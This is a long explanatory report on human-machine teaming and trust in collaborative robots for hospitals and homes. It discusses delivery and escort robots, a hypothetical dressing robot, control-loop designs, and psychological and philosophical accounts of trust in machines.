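# Human-machine teaming and trust in collaborative robots in healthcare and the home

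## Robots that work beside people in hospitals and homes

A collaborative robot shares a workspace and a task with people, often within arm's reach. The term comes from manufacturing, where it usually means a robotic arm that passes parts to a worker or holds a panel steady while the worker fastens it. Hospitals have since adopted similar robots, mostly to carry things and sometimes to guide visitors, and several companies want to sell them to households. Researchers who treat the person and the machine as partners with a common goal call this human-machine teaming. They want to know when the person has good reason to trust the machine, and what engineers could do to provide that reason.

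In a factory, the owner can arrange the room around the robot. BMW tested Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot repeated one job, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours. Even so, BMW's account of the pilot includes additional safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

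A ward or a living room rarely allows that. The people near the robot have had no training with it, and some of them are ill, frightened, confused or four years old. They walk off when they like. When Diligent Robotics (2026) announced a new model of its hospital robot, its founder Andrea Thomaz described hallways full of fast-moving people, doors and carts in tight spaces, and conceded that the company's first robots often had to move conservatively there. Homes add clutter that nobody has standardised: Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists beds of different heights, towels of every size and material and objects half hidden behind other objects, and then children, pets, stairs and hot appliances. Some of the most useful jobs also require touch. A robot cannot put a jumper on someone from behind a fence, and pushing on a body is exactly what a factory barrier exists to prevent.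 (Personal care robots have a safety standard of their own.)

### What is in use and what is only announced

Fetching and carrying in hospitals is the only job covered here that fleets of robots already do. Diligent's Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm and pixelated eyes, takes medication, lab samples and supplies between departments, and the company says more than 25 US hospitals use it. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes three Moxis at the 900-bed Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and eight at a 528-bed hospital in Rochester, New York. Moxi 2.0 began reaching hospitals in August 2026. Six delivery robots have worked in two Moscow hospitals since March 2026, according to *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

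Claims about hours saved need checking because they come from the robots' makers and the institutions that use them. Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits Moxi with more than 40,000 deliveries and 16,000 staff hours saved, or 24 minutes a delivery. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a medical assistant at Hancock Health in Indiana who used to spend just over ninety minutes a day on ten to fifteen specimen runs, or about six to nine minutes a run. Moscow's robots covered just over 2,000 kilometres and, by the city's count, freed nearly 3,000 hours, but a person would walk that distance in about 500. Waiting for lifts and for someone to take the delivery may explain the difference, or the hours saved may be overstated.

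PYMNTS also lists Relay Robotics' delivery robots at a Florida hospital, and a robot for moving empty beds that NEURA Robotics launched on 30 September 2026. NEURA's figure of 1,300 staff hours a year per bed robot is a projection. Ordinary practical problems may be holding back the whole category. Beth Ripley, innovation chief at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, named repair capacity and repeatable performance as the barriers to expansion (Health Data Management, *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots*, 2026).

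Robots that escort people are harder to find. The closest case is at a children's hospital in Baoding, in northern China. 人民網's *大忙しの病院のロボット「職員」* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, describes two rabbit-shaped robots in the outpatient lobby that answer questions and lead visitors to where they want to go, stopping for anyone in the way. *北京：AI机器人全流程陪伴患者就诊* (孙, 2026) describes an "escort robot" at Beijing Shijitan Hospital, but it is a palm-sized device that patients take from a dispenser and carry with them while it speaks directions.

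Dressing and feeding robots do more intimate work than the hospital fleets above, none of which does either task. A feeding robot is an arm, typically mounted on a table or wheelchair, that lifts food to a person's mouth. A dressing robot holds a garment and draws it over the body. David Marshall, the chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai, makes a similar distinction between hospital robots' work and intimate care. "Robots touch things and people touch people," he told CBS News, adding that a robot could never help a patient brush their teeth. A 2025 systematic review in *Geriatric Nursing*, which Market Business News summarises, covered 41 studies of robots for older people, including their use in emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. It reported concerns about usability and safety alongside benefits for depression and quality of life, but those benefits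 are not evidence that a robot can dress a person.

A mobile home assistant moves about a home to tidy, fetch and carry. The most talked-about candidate of 2026 is NEO, a two-legged robot from the company 1X that is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes one of the first press trials, in which a person in a VR headset steered NEO throughout. The robot took over a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The first owners should expect NEO to do only basic chores alone, with a 1X employee guiding it remotely through the rest by appointment.

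1X is producing its humanoid household robot, NEO, in Hayward, California, and gave its own employees priority for the first units. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company aims to deliver to private customers by the end of the year. 1X says buyers reserved the whole first year's output within five days, though a reservation costs only a refundable $200. According to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 1X admits it is still refining its goal of helping elderly or disabled people.

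NEO is also a general-purpose humanoid, a robot shaped like a person so that it can use the rooms and tools people already have. Humanoids do far less work so far than companies' announcements suggest. Alex Zhou, founder of the company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand are actually working and most of the rest serve as entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites his estimate and notes that Agility Robotics, one of the longest-established humanoid companies, reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus to customers in late 2027, a delay that Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes to problems with hands, durability and AI. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng has put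 its IRON into mass production, but its representatives told reporters only that such machines will do household chores one day (Live Science, *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*).

### How such a robot senses, plans and acts

All these robots run some version of the same loop. Cameras and laser rangefinders detect the surroundings, and robots that handle objects may also have touch and force sensors in their hands. Software uses the readings to estimate where the robot is, where the people are and what is within reach. A planner picks the next move towards the goal, such as a path down the corridor that leaves room for a trolley, and motor controllers carry it out. The loop repeats many times a second so that the robot can adjust as people and objects move. Diligent says that Moxi 2.0 can respond more quickly in a crowded hallway partly because it interprets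 its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster than the previous model. Its safety and autonomy software runs on board, so the robot can keep working in dead spots in the hospital Wi-Fi.

Engineers can write a rule that determines how a robot acts on what it senses. *Architecting Explainable Service Robots*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, describes a controller of this kind for a robot that accompanies patients. It stops or moves the robot according to the patient's fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between patient and robot, with an upper and a lower limit for each. With limits from the ranges the paper considers, the robot could stop if the patient is more than 6 metres away or fatigue passes 0.7, and start again once the distance is under 3 metres and fatigue is under 0.3. A nurse can read this rule and ask for a fatigue limit other than 0.7.

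The alternative is a learned policy, a controller that engineers train on data, so that nobody writes its rule of action by hand. In symbols it is a function

$$a = \pi_\theta(o, g),$$

where $o$ is what the sensors register at a given moment, $g$ is the goal (perhaps an instruction in words), $a$ is the command to the motors, and $\theta$ is a very large set of numerical parameters. In the simplest kind of training, a computer adjusts $\theta$ until the policy's commands resemble those in recorded examples, such as a person steering the robot through the task. Vision-language-action models, which several humanoid makers use, are policies of this sort with camera images for $o$ and a sentence for $g$. 1X has gone a more roundabout way with its newest model for NEO. The model first generates a short video of how the task ought to look and then converts the video into movements, and SMARTmania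 puts the cost at twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion.

Learned policies are attractive for household robots because nobody can write rules for every object a robot will handle. In September 2026 Figure published a trial of its learned policy Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that were not used in training. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable policy without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. Because the trial compared two learned policies, the results suggest how much the extra data helps but don't show how a programmed controller would have done. At a 56% success rate, the robot is far from reliable enough to do the laundry unsupervised, let alone to be left alone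 with a frail person.

With a learned policy, engineers give up the ability to read the robot's rules. No entry in $\theta$ corresponds to "halt at 6 metres", and Bersani and colleagues name machine learning among the techniques that make robots opaque to the people around them. In practice, developers combine the two approaches by adding a few hand-chosen rules to a learned policy. For example, 1X intends to block cooking entirely on the first NEOs and lets owners mark rooms as off limits.

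### A hospital visit and a cardigan

Two examples will be useful from here on. *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, by Bersani, Camilli and colleagues (2023), describes the first. A robot meets a patient at the entrance of a hospital ward and leads the way to the waiting room. It then drives to wherever the doctor is, follows the doctor to a storage room, where the two fetch the equipment for the visit, and follows the doctor back to the office. Finally, it returns to the waiting room and brings the patient to the office.

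The researchers call the sequence a mission and each of its four parts a service. The mission succeeds if the robot delivers all four services within the designer's time limit. Even if each service succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the mission would succeed only about 81% of the time. Success also depends on much that the robot can't control. The patient may tire, or ignore the robot and stay put, the doctor may be at the far end of the ward, and the battery may be low.

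The second case is invented and set in a home. Someone who can lift their arms only partway sits on the edge of the bed and wants to put on a cardigan. A two-armed robot holds a sleeve open near the person's hand, pulls it up the arm to the shoulder, brings the cardigan round the back and starts on the other side. The person helps as far as they can by pushing a hand forward or leaning. The cloth hides the arm from the cameras just when the elbow's position matters most, so the robot has to rely largely on force readings, and a thumb caught in the cuff can produce much the same reading as a tight sleeve. Cloth and bodies vary so much that the controller would most likely be a learned policy. There may be no nurse in the room, and a failure could hurt the person, whereas a failure in the hospital case might only delay an appointment.

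In the 2023 paper that describes the hospital mission, Bersani and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and the University of Bergamo propose that people's trust in a robot teammate should rest on dependability and interpretable behaviour. The robot should come with guarantees, backed by formal analysis, that it will do its job, and it should explain its actions in terms that the people around it can follow. They present this as a first step, and the work has continued. *Human-Machine Interaction, Intersymbolic AI and Explainability*, a KASTEL project page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists five papers from the group, the latest from 2026. In the hospital mission, which the researchers use to illustrate the idea, the robot's controller is a rule with adjustable limits, and time determines whether the mission succeeds. It is much less clear how much of the approach carries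 over to a robot that uses a learned policy to help someone dress.

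## What human-machine teaming means

In human-machine teaming, people and autonomous machines depend on each other and coordinate to reach a shared goal. The idea comes from the psychology of human teams. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the psychologist Eduardo Salas's 1992 definition of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. It also separates task-work, which members do to fill their own roles, from team-work, which keeps the members coordinated. A hospital robot does task-work when it drives down a corridor, and team-work when it slows down for a patient or announces that it will be back in ten minutes.

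A robot shares a goal only in a limited sense, since the definition doesn't require it to want anything. Its controller has a target, such as getting the patient to the waiting room within the time limit, and the patient wants to get there too.

Researchers disagree about how much the machine must be able to do alone. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rates teaming as high in human involvement but only low to medium in machine autonomy, and reserves the term "human-autonomy teaming" for highly autonomous partners. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) assumes a machine that can already carry out its tasks without help. By that standard, the NEO in the press trial was not a teammate because it was steered remotely.

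### Who decides what

Engineers usually describe a person's control over an autonomous machine as either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop. A human-in-the-loop machine waits for a person's decision or input at set points, and a human-on-the-loop machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues compare human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control with teaming in a rescue where a drone has found someone drowning and could drop a flotation device. With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person to send it and asks for input on particular tasks. With a human on the loop, it may start the delivery on its own, and a person can cancel. In a team, the responders and the drone combine what they know before the device is dropped. If a boat is about to reach the victim, the device could get in the rescuers' way.

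The hospital mission contains similar choices:

| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to leave the entrance | A nurse gives the order | The robot leaves when the patient arrives, and a nurse can call it back | The robot proposes leaving, the patient asks to sit for a minute, and the robot recalculates the schedule |
| What to do when the patient tires halfway | The robot stops and waits for a nurse to choose between resting and going on | The robot stops and restarts by its own fatigue limits, and a nurse can override it | The robot reports the patient's fatigue and the time left. The nurse knows that the doctor is running late, so they settle on a long rest |
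| Whether to fetch the equipment first | A nurse confirms each service before it starts | The robot keeps to the planned order unless a nurse intervenes | The robot or a nurse can suggest a new order, and the robot shows what it would do to the finishing time |

In teaming, the last column, the robot, the nurse and the patient each hold information that the others lack, and the decision uses all of it. They do not decide by vote, since a patient who refuses to walk any further settles the matter, and Cleland-Huang and colleagues still include human intervention in teaming. This takes more of the nurse's time than glancing at a screen. The robot that Bersani and colleagues describe, with its fixed order of services and adjustable stopping limits, is closest to on-the-loop control, provided that somebody is supervising it.

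### Eight capabilities of a machine partner

Cleland-Huang and colleagues list eight capabilities that a machine partner needs. They take the list from the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The guide is based on a 2016–17 literature search and is intended for people who write the requirements for new systems. A related MITRE paper, *Quenching the Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, is aimed at military purchasing and lists ten themes. The two extra themes, design process and information presentation, concern how engineers build the system. All the worked examples in Cleland-Huang and colleagues' paper involve drones, so the ward and home examples below are this report's own illustrations.

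Observability means that people can see how far the robot has got with its task. A screen at the nurses' station could show which of the four services is under way and how far behind the patient has fallen. Cleland-Huang and colleagues extend the idea so that the robot must also detect what the people are doing. Predictability means that people can tell what the robot will do next. A patient who doesn't know that the robot is about to go and find the doctor may well get up and follow it. The robot could probably prevent this by saying a sentence to the patient before it leaves.

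Three more capabilities help people think about the task. Directing attention means warning them of serious problems. This is difficult because a nurse with a full ward will soon ignore a robot that reports everything. The drone system always shows essential alerts. It gives the rest a priority from 1 to 5 and shows them only if the screen is not too full. On a ward, a fall would be essential and a half-empty battery could wait. Solution exploration lets the person and the machine compare options using what each knows, as with the finishing times in the table above. Adaptability means coping with the unexpected. If one of the person's shoulders is stiffer than usual one morning, the dressing robot could start with that arm.

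The remaining three capabilities are about coordination. Directability means that people can redirect the robot while it is working. Someone with an arm halfway into a cardigan should be able to say "stop" or "lower" and have the robot comply at once. The robot should also ask for help when its confidence is low. Calibrated trust here means that the robot indicates how well it is likely to perform in the current situation. The dressing robot might signal that cloth is hiding the elbow and that its estimate of the arm's position is poor. Common ground means shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions. The robot needs a record of which arm the person means by "my good arm", and the person needs to know that the robot can't see through wool.

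These capabilities can conflict. Every extra display that makes the robot more observable also takes some of the nurse's attention. Cleland-Huang and colleagues offer worked examples rather than measurements, so a hospital can't tell from their paper which of the eight to pay for first.

### Building the capabilities into the control loop

MAPE-K is a standard design for software that adjusts itself while it runs. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and the knowledge base that all four phases share. It is a more elaborate form of the loop that every robot runs. In the ordinary version, engineers try to keep people out of the loop, but Cleland-Huang and colleagues include them in every phase.

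In the example of the patient who tires halfway to the waiting room, the ordinary loop monitors the robot's position and battery level. The extended loop also monitors the people, including the patient's pace and how quickly the nurse answers messages. In the analysis phase, the software estimates whether the patient can still arrive on time and shows the nurse a continuously updated view, since a still picture would be out of date within seconds. During planning, the nurse can change the goal or the order of services. The software also plans its own communication, and can send fewer alerts if the nurse's replies are slowing down. To carry out the plan, the nurse brings a chair while the robot goes to find the doctor. The knowledge base holds runtime models, which are descriptions of the robot, the task and the people that the software keeps up to date during the mission.

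Small design choices inside this loop matter a good deal. When the drone's image recognition detects a possible victim, it produces two scores. The confidence score is the probability that it has classified the object correctly, and the reliability score accounts for noisy images and scenes unlike its training data. If reliability is too low, the drone prompts a person to confirm or reject the sighting. If nobody answers within a set time, the software logs the failure and the drone decides without human input.

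That default makes sense over a river, where someone may drown while the drone waits, but it would be a bad one for the robot helping with the cardigan. If the robot cannot tell whether the cuff has caught a thumb, it may ask and get no reply because the person is in pain or hasn't heard. Pausing does very little harm here, so the robot should stop pulling if it gets no reply.

### When the person and the machine have rival plans

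Once both partners can plan, their plans can conflict. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and give the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 as examples. Flight-control software called MCAS wrongly registered that the angle of the wings to the oncoming air was too steep, so it pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. Nothing in the system could detect the conflict. Software tends to prevail in such conflicts because it acts faster than people do.

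A milder version could occur when a robot helps someone dress. The person's elbow catches and they pull back. The controller registers the resistance as tight cloth and pulls harder, so the person pulls back again. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest detecting the repeating cycle and limiting the machine's autonomy until a person restores it. A drone could hover in the meantime, but a dressing robot would need its own safe state, because freezing could leave the sleeve tight around the person's elbow.

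A patient who is too polite to resist a robot may follow it to the point of exhaustion. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) presents a formal model of a person and a battery-powered mobile robot, and uses simulated runs to estimate how likely the person is to become fully exhausted while the robot is still moving. The aim is to ensure that the robot's plan does not override human needs. A tug-of-war detector would miss this problem because the patient keeps following without resistance, so the robot has to monitor fatigue directly.

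There may also be more than two plans. If the nurse wants the robot to hurry and the patient wants to rest, somebody at the hospital must have decided beforehand whose wish comes first. Cleland-Huang and colleagues built their models for several people and several drones. They warn that partnerships may look quite different with one operator, one machine or very high stakes, all of which apply to the cardigan case.

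### What researchers have been calling a team

Many experiments on "teams" don't involve anything like this. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 studies from 53 papers, selected from a search of three databases for experiments published before April 2025. It codes each study by characteristics that psychologists use to classify human teams, then groups the studies that match. Five groups contained at least three studies.

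The largest cluster, with 18 studies, is the AI assistant, where software recommends something, such as a label for a photograph, and one person makes the final decision. In 11 studies, at least three members with different roles work together closely. One of these puts an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a simulated reconnaissance flight. Six studies make a person and an AI system pass work back and forth, typically because neither can do every step. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for instance, one player may have to chop and the other to fry. Four studies give one person and one AI system the same job, such as scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League*, and three do this with larger groups. The other 12 studies fit none of the five clusters.

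Hughes and Habli then compared these studies with the usual definitions, which require the AI system to act as a team member with unique and complementary capabilities. They found that the definitions give no workable way to tell a teammate from a tool. In the AI assistant cluster, the person could do the whole job alone and always makes the final decision, so it is hard to explain what makes the software more than a tool. In the clusters where everyone does the same job, nobody's capabilities are unique. A strict reading would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46%. Yet Hughes and Habli point out that, with some generosity, one could also describe an automatic light or a calculator in the language of teams. They do not settle which characteristics should count.

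Only one researcher coded their sample, and the search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" (or a variant such as "teaming") in the title or keywords, which may leave out much of the work on robots. Just one study is labeled "healthcare", a simulation in which four people and an AI system diagnose and treat a patient. Games were the most common application.

Their vocabulary is still useful for the two running examples. Interdependence can be pooled (members contribute without interacting), sequential (one must act before another can), reciprocal (two members go back and forth) or intensive (everyone works together at once). Roles are functional if members could not swap them and divisional if they could. The leader may be an external manager, one designated member, members in rotation or several members at once. Communication can run through a central member, along a chain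 of command, or freely among everyone, which they call a star. A team's life span is either ad hoc or long term.

| Characteristic | Hospital mission | Cardigan |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Sequential from one service to the next, reciprocal while robot and patient walk together | Reciprocal, since each movement depends on the other's last one |
| Roles | Functional: the robot can't examine a patient | Functional: only the person can push a hand through the sleeve |
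| Leadership | Closest to an external manager, because the designer fixes the services, their order and the time limit | Designated: the person decides, provided the robot complies |
| Communication | Through a central member, the robot, which travels between patient and doctor | A chain from person to robot, much of it through force and movement |
| Life span | Ad hoc for the patient, long term for the doctor | Long term, perhaps every morning |

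No study in the sample had an external manager, so the hospital mission matches none of the five clusters. The cardigan example matches a cluster of six studies on the four characteristics Hughes and Habli used to group them (they left out life span because many experiments didn't specify it). Those six include two studies with *Overcooked*, one with the board game *Ticket to Ride* and one with a simulated hostage rescue. None of them involves a machine that pulls on someone's arm. Hughes and Habli warn against applying findings from one type of team to another, and here even a matching type gives little reason to think the findings apply.

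### Tool or teammate

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate". Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to two visions from the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend a person's own abilities within a system that the person controls. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known later proponent of Engelbart's view. In a passage Tong quotes, he asks designers to turn from "intelligent autonomous teammates" to "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices", and he calls a good one a "supertool".

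As part of his case, Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate scales and wants machines that are high on both, although people often assume that more automation must mean less control. A digital camera automatically adjusts for light and steadies the image, but the photographer keeps fine control of the picture. Designers who picture a teammate tend to imitate human company instead. For a dressing robot, that could mean working on a face and small talk when a stop button that a weak hand can press would serve the person better.

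The other part is about responsibility. Tong argues that calling a machine a teammate suggests that agency is spread across the team, which makes it unclear who is responsible, whereas nobody thinks a tool shares the blame. Lou and colleagues favour the language of teams but concede that AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions in the way a human teammate can.

The best reply comes from research on joint activity, meaning work in which what one party does depends on what the other is doing. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that such work needs an agreement, often unspoken, to keep coordinating and to repair misunderstandings. The parties must also be able to predict and direct each other and maintain common ground. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) distinguish dependence that the task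 requires from dependence that is merely helpful. The sleeve cannot go on unless the person's arm is in it, whereas leaning forward only makes the job easier. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should identify both kinds of dependence and use them to work out what each party has to see, predict and direct.

Most of Shneiderman's objections don't apply to this reply, because it doesn't assume that the robot is like a colleague. People need to coordinate with a machine that acts on its own near them, whatever they call it. The two sides also want many of the same features, such as predictable behaviour and a way for a person to take over. They disagree more about initiative. A supertool leaves the initiative with its user, while a team player might interrupt the nurse, unasked, to report that the patient looks too tired for the planned route. On a busy ward that interruption could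 be valuable or maddening, whether the robot is called a tool or a teammate.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, offers a third picture, in which people handle autonomous systems much as dog handlers work with trained dogs. A handler can't see why a dog does what it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present while engineers train a system, and to try to trick it, so that they see its failures first-hand. The handler stays in charge and is responsible for the result. Wood argues that handlers should view the machine as a teammate, because treating it like a hammer would make them forget how unpredictable it can be, but he doesn't claim that it really is one.

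Wood lists several ways the comparison fails. One fault can spread through many networked machines at once, and people can become so attached to a robot that they take risks for it. His argument is mainly about professionals. In healthcare, a nurse who works with the same escort robot for a year could become a handler in his sense, but a patient who met it at the entrance five minutes ago could not. The person with the cardigan would get to know the robot over many mornings, but played no part in training it, and a software update could suddenly make much of that familiarity useless.

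A robot is a stronger candidate for being called a teammate rather than a tool if it changes its plan in response to what people do and tell it, lets them know about the change early enough to respond, and accepts correction partway through. Responding to people isn't enough, because a lift door does that when it reopens for someone's foot. An escort robot that only halts when the patient falls too far behind is not very different from the door. Moxi's basic delivery job needs little of this coordination, since one person loads the sample and another unloads it, so "tool" describes the arrangement well.

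An experiment could make the question less a matter of wording. Researchers could switch off a robot's team-work, meaning its announcements, requests for help and adjustments to the person, and leave its task-work alone. If the patient still reached the office on time and no more tired than before, the escort robot was a tool and its team-work was only a courtesy. Researchers should not try this with a robot that helps a frail person put on a cardigan, because pulling the sleeve without warning and ignoring the person's resistance could injure them.

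## What it means to trust a robot

A patient has to decide whether to walk with an escort robot, whether it is a tool or a teammate, and she may rely on it without trusting it. Suppose a patient with a weak hip needs the bathroom at night. The nurses are busy with an emergency, and the only help in the corridor is a robot with a handrail. She thinks the robot is unsafe, but she takes hold of the rail because no one else can help her. Her distrust is justified if the robot's brakes are worn.

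The man in the next room thinks the same robot is excellent, but he has never used it because a nurse has always reached him first. He trusts the robot without relying on it, although its faulty brakes make it untrustworthy. On the floor below, a robot with good brakes stays in a cupboard because the staff are convinced it will run someone over. That robot is trustworthy, but nobody trusts it or relies on it.

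Trust is an attitude towards a robot, while reliance is the act of leaving a job to it. Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust deserved, including the robot's brakes and the people who are supposed to maintain them. A hospital could easily confuse these. If patients use a robot every night, its usage figures will be high even if most of the patients are afraid of it.

### Trust as an attitude

Bersani and colleagues take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust in a robot therefore matters only when the patient needs the robot for something and something could go wrong.

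Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. What people see and hear gives them beliefs about the robot. Those beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit, which they often don't. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People confident in their own skill may also prefer to do the job themselves. Lee and See therefore object to defining trust as a behaviour, because this would mix the effects of trust with those of workload and self-confidence.

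Reliance on automation can go wrong in two ways, called misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

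### Ability, benevolence and integrity

An older definition treats trust as an intention, one step beyond an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions and connects them through perceived risk, which a person weighs against trust as an attitude to arrive at trust as an intention. For example, a patient may think equally well of the robot everywhere on the ward but refuse to walk with it beside a staircase, where the risk seems greater.

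In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person's willingness to trust depends partly on how trusting they are in general and partly on three qualities they perceive in the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A capable and principled manager with no attachment to the employee might use a confession of mistakes to benefit the company, while a kind but incompetent one could wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong people. Predictability isn't enough for trust, because employees won't bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings it.

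A robot can have ability, but the task has to be specified. Moxi's record of carrying lab samples, for example, is no evidence that it could steady a patient.

Benevolence is much harder to apply to a robot, because it seems to require intentions. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, note that Lee and See recast the three qualities as performance, process and purpose for this reason. Purpose, which replaces benevolence, concerns why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as the designers intended. A linen robot that a short-staffed ward uses as a walking frame therefore doesn't meet the purpose criterion, however good its designers' intentions were. Purpose is a weak substitute for the mentor's care for one particular employee, because the designers have never met the patient and their company has the profit motive that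 Mayer and colleagues set aside.

Integrity falls somewhere in between. An escort robot programmed to stop when the patient's fatigue passes 0.7 keeps to that rule, though nothing ever tempts it to do otherwise. A patient who learns the rule can decide whether it is acceptable. Lee and See's counterpart to integrity is process, meaning whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. If the robot runs a learned policy, the patient has no written rule to judge and must guess at one from the robot's behaviour.

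Trust in a robot can start from its performance, but it can also start from its purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of faith in it. A patient at the ward entrance is probably in a similar position. She has never seen the robot work, but she may trust it because a hospital chose it, much as people trust an unfamiliar engineer because of the training and regulation behind the job. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis can be fragile, so one bad stumble in the corridor might end hers.

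### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Many philosophers would deny that the patient can trust the robot. People rely on a chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many who study the subject would not call this reliance trust.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on other people's good will towards us, not merely on their habits, their fear of punishment or their interest in profit. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy there and rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, although they no longer trust the people around them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they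 might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, let alone betrayed them. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about an alarm clock that breaks.

On Baier's account, trusting someone means relying on their good will, and a robot has none. A robot that drops a patient has therefore failed the patient in the same way an alarm clock would. Making the robot more reliable wouldn't change this, since Kant was about as reliable as a person can be and his neighbours still only relied on him. Dependability, the first of the Milan programme's two foundations, would give people grounds for relying on a robot but nothing to trust in Baier's sense.

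One reply is that psychologists and engineers need a word for an attitude that people demonstrably have. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another operator. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decisions when they knew they were delegating to a machine. Baier could accept this result and ask researchers to call the attitude confidence.

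In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) treats the dispute as a choice about how to design a concept of trust. He says the concept should separate trust from reliance, help explain things, fit people's emotional responses and account for distrust. Lee and See's concept seems to do most of this. It separates the patient's distrust from her reliance at three in the morning, and it helps explain who delegates what. It does worst on emotional responses, because it doesn't explain why betrayal should feel different from a breakdown.

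People may well feel betrayed by a robot, particularly one that talks. Lee and See note that people attribute motives to machines as they take on human characteristics such as speech. But the feeling could be mistaken, and if so, a company that gives its robot a warm voice is encouraging the mistake.

A better reply is that a person who trusts a robot is trusting the people who design and deploy it. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. Baier herself analyses trust as a three-place relation in which one party trusts another with something valued. The patient trusts the hospital with her safety, and the hospital uses the robot to look after it. If the manufacturer knew that the robot's brakes wore out early and kept quiet, it has betrayed her. Baier also gives the example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple.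 The babysitter means well but has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her. A company would also overstep if it used its dressing robot's cameras to assess the owner's furniture and recommend a new bed.

Treating trust in a robot as trust in the people behind it doesn't account for every failure. A robot's learned policy might misread the pull of a cardigan sleeve in a way that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed, and the robot might injure the shoulder of the person it was dressing. Nobody would have betrayed that person. Patients also rarely know who designed, bought or maintained the robot. Even so, this view of trust seems right, because people can answer for what happened. Researchers can still use Lee and See's definition for what someone expects of the machine.

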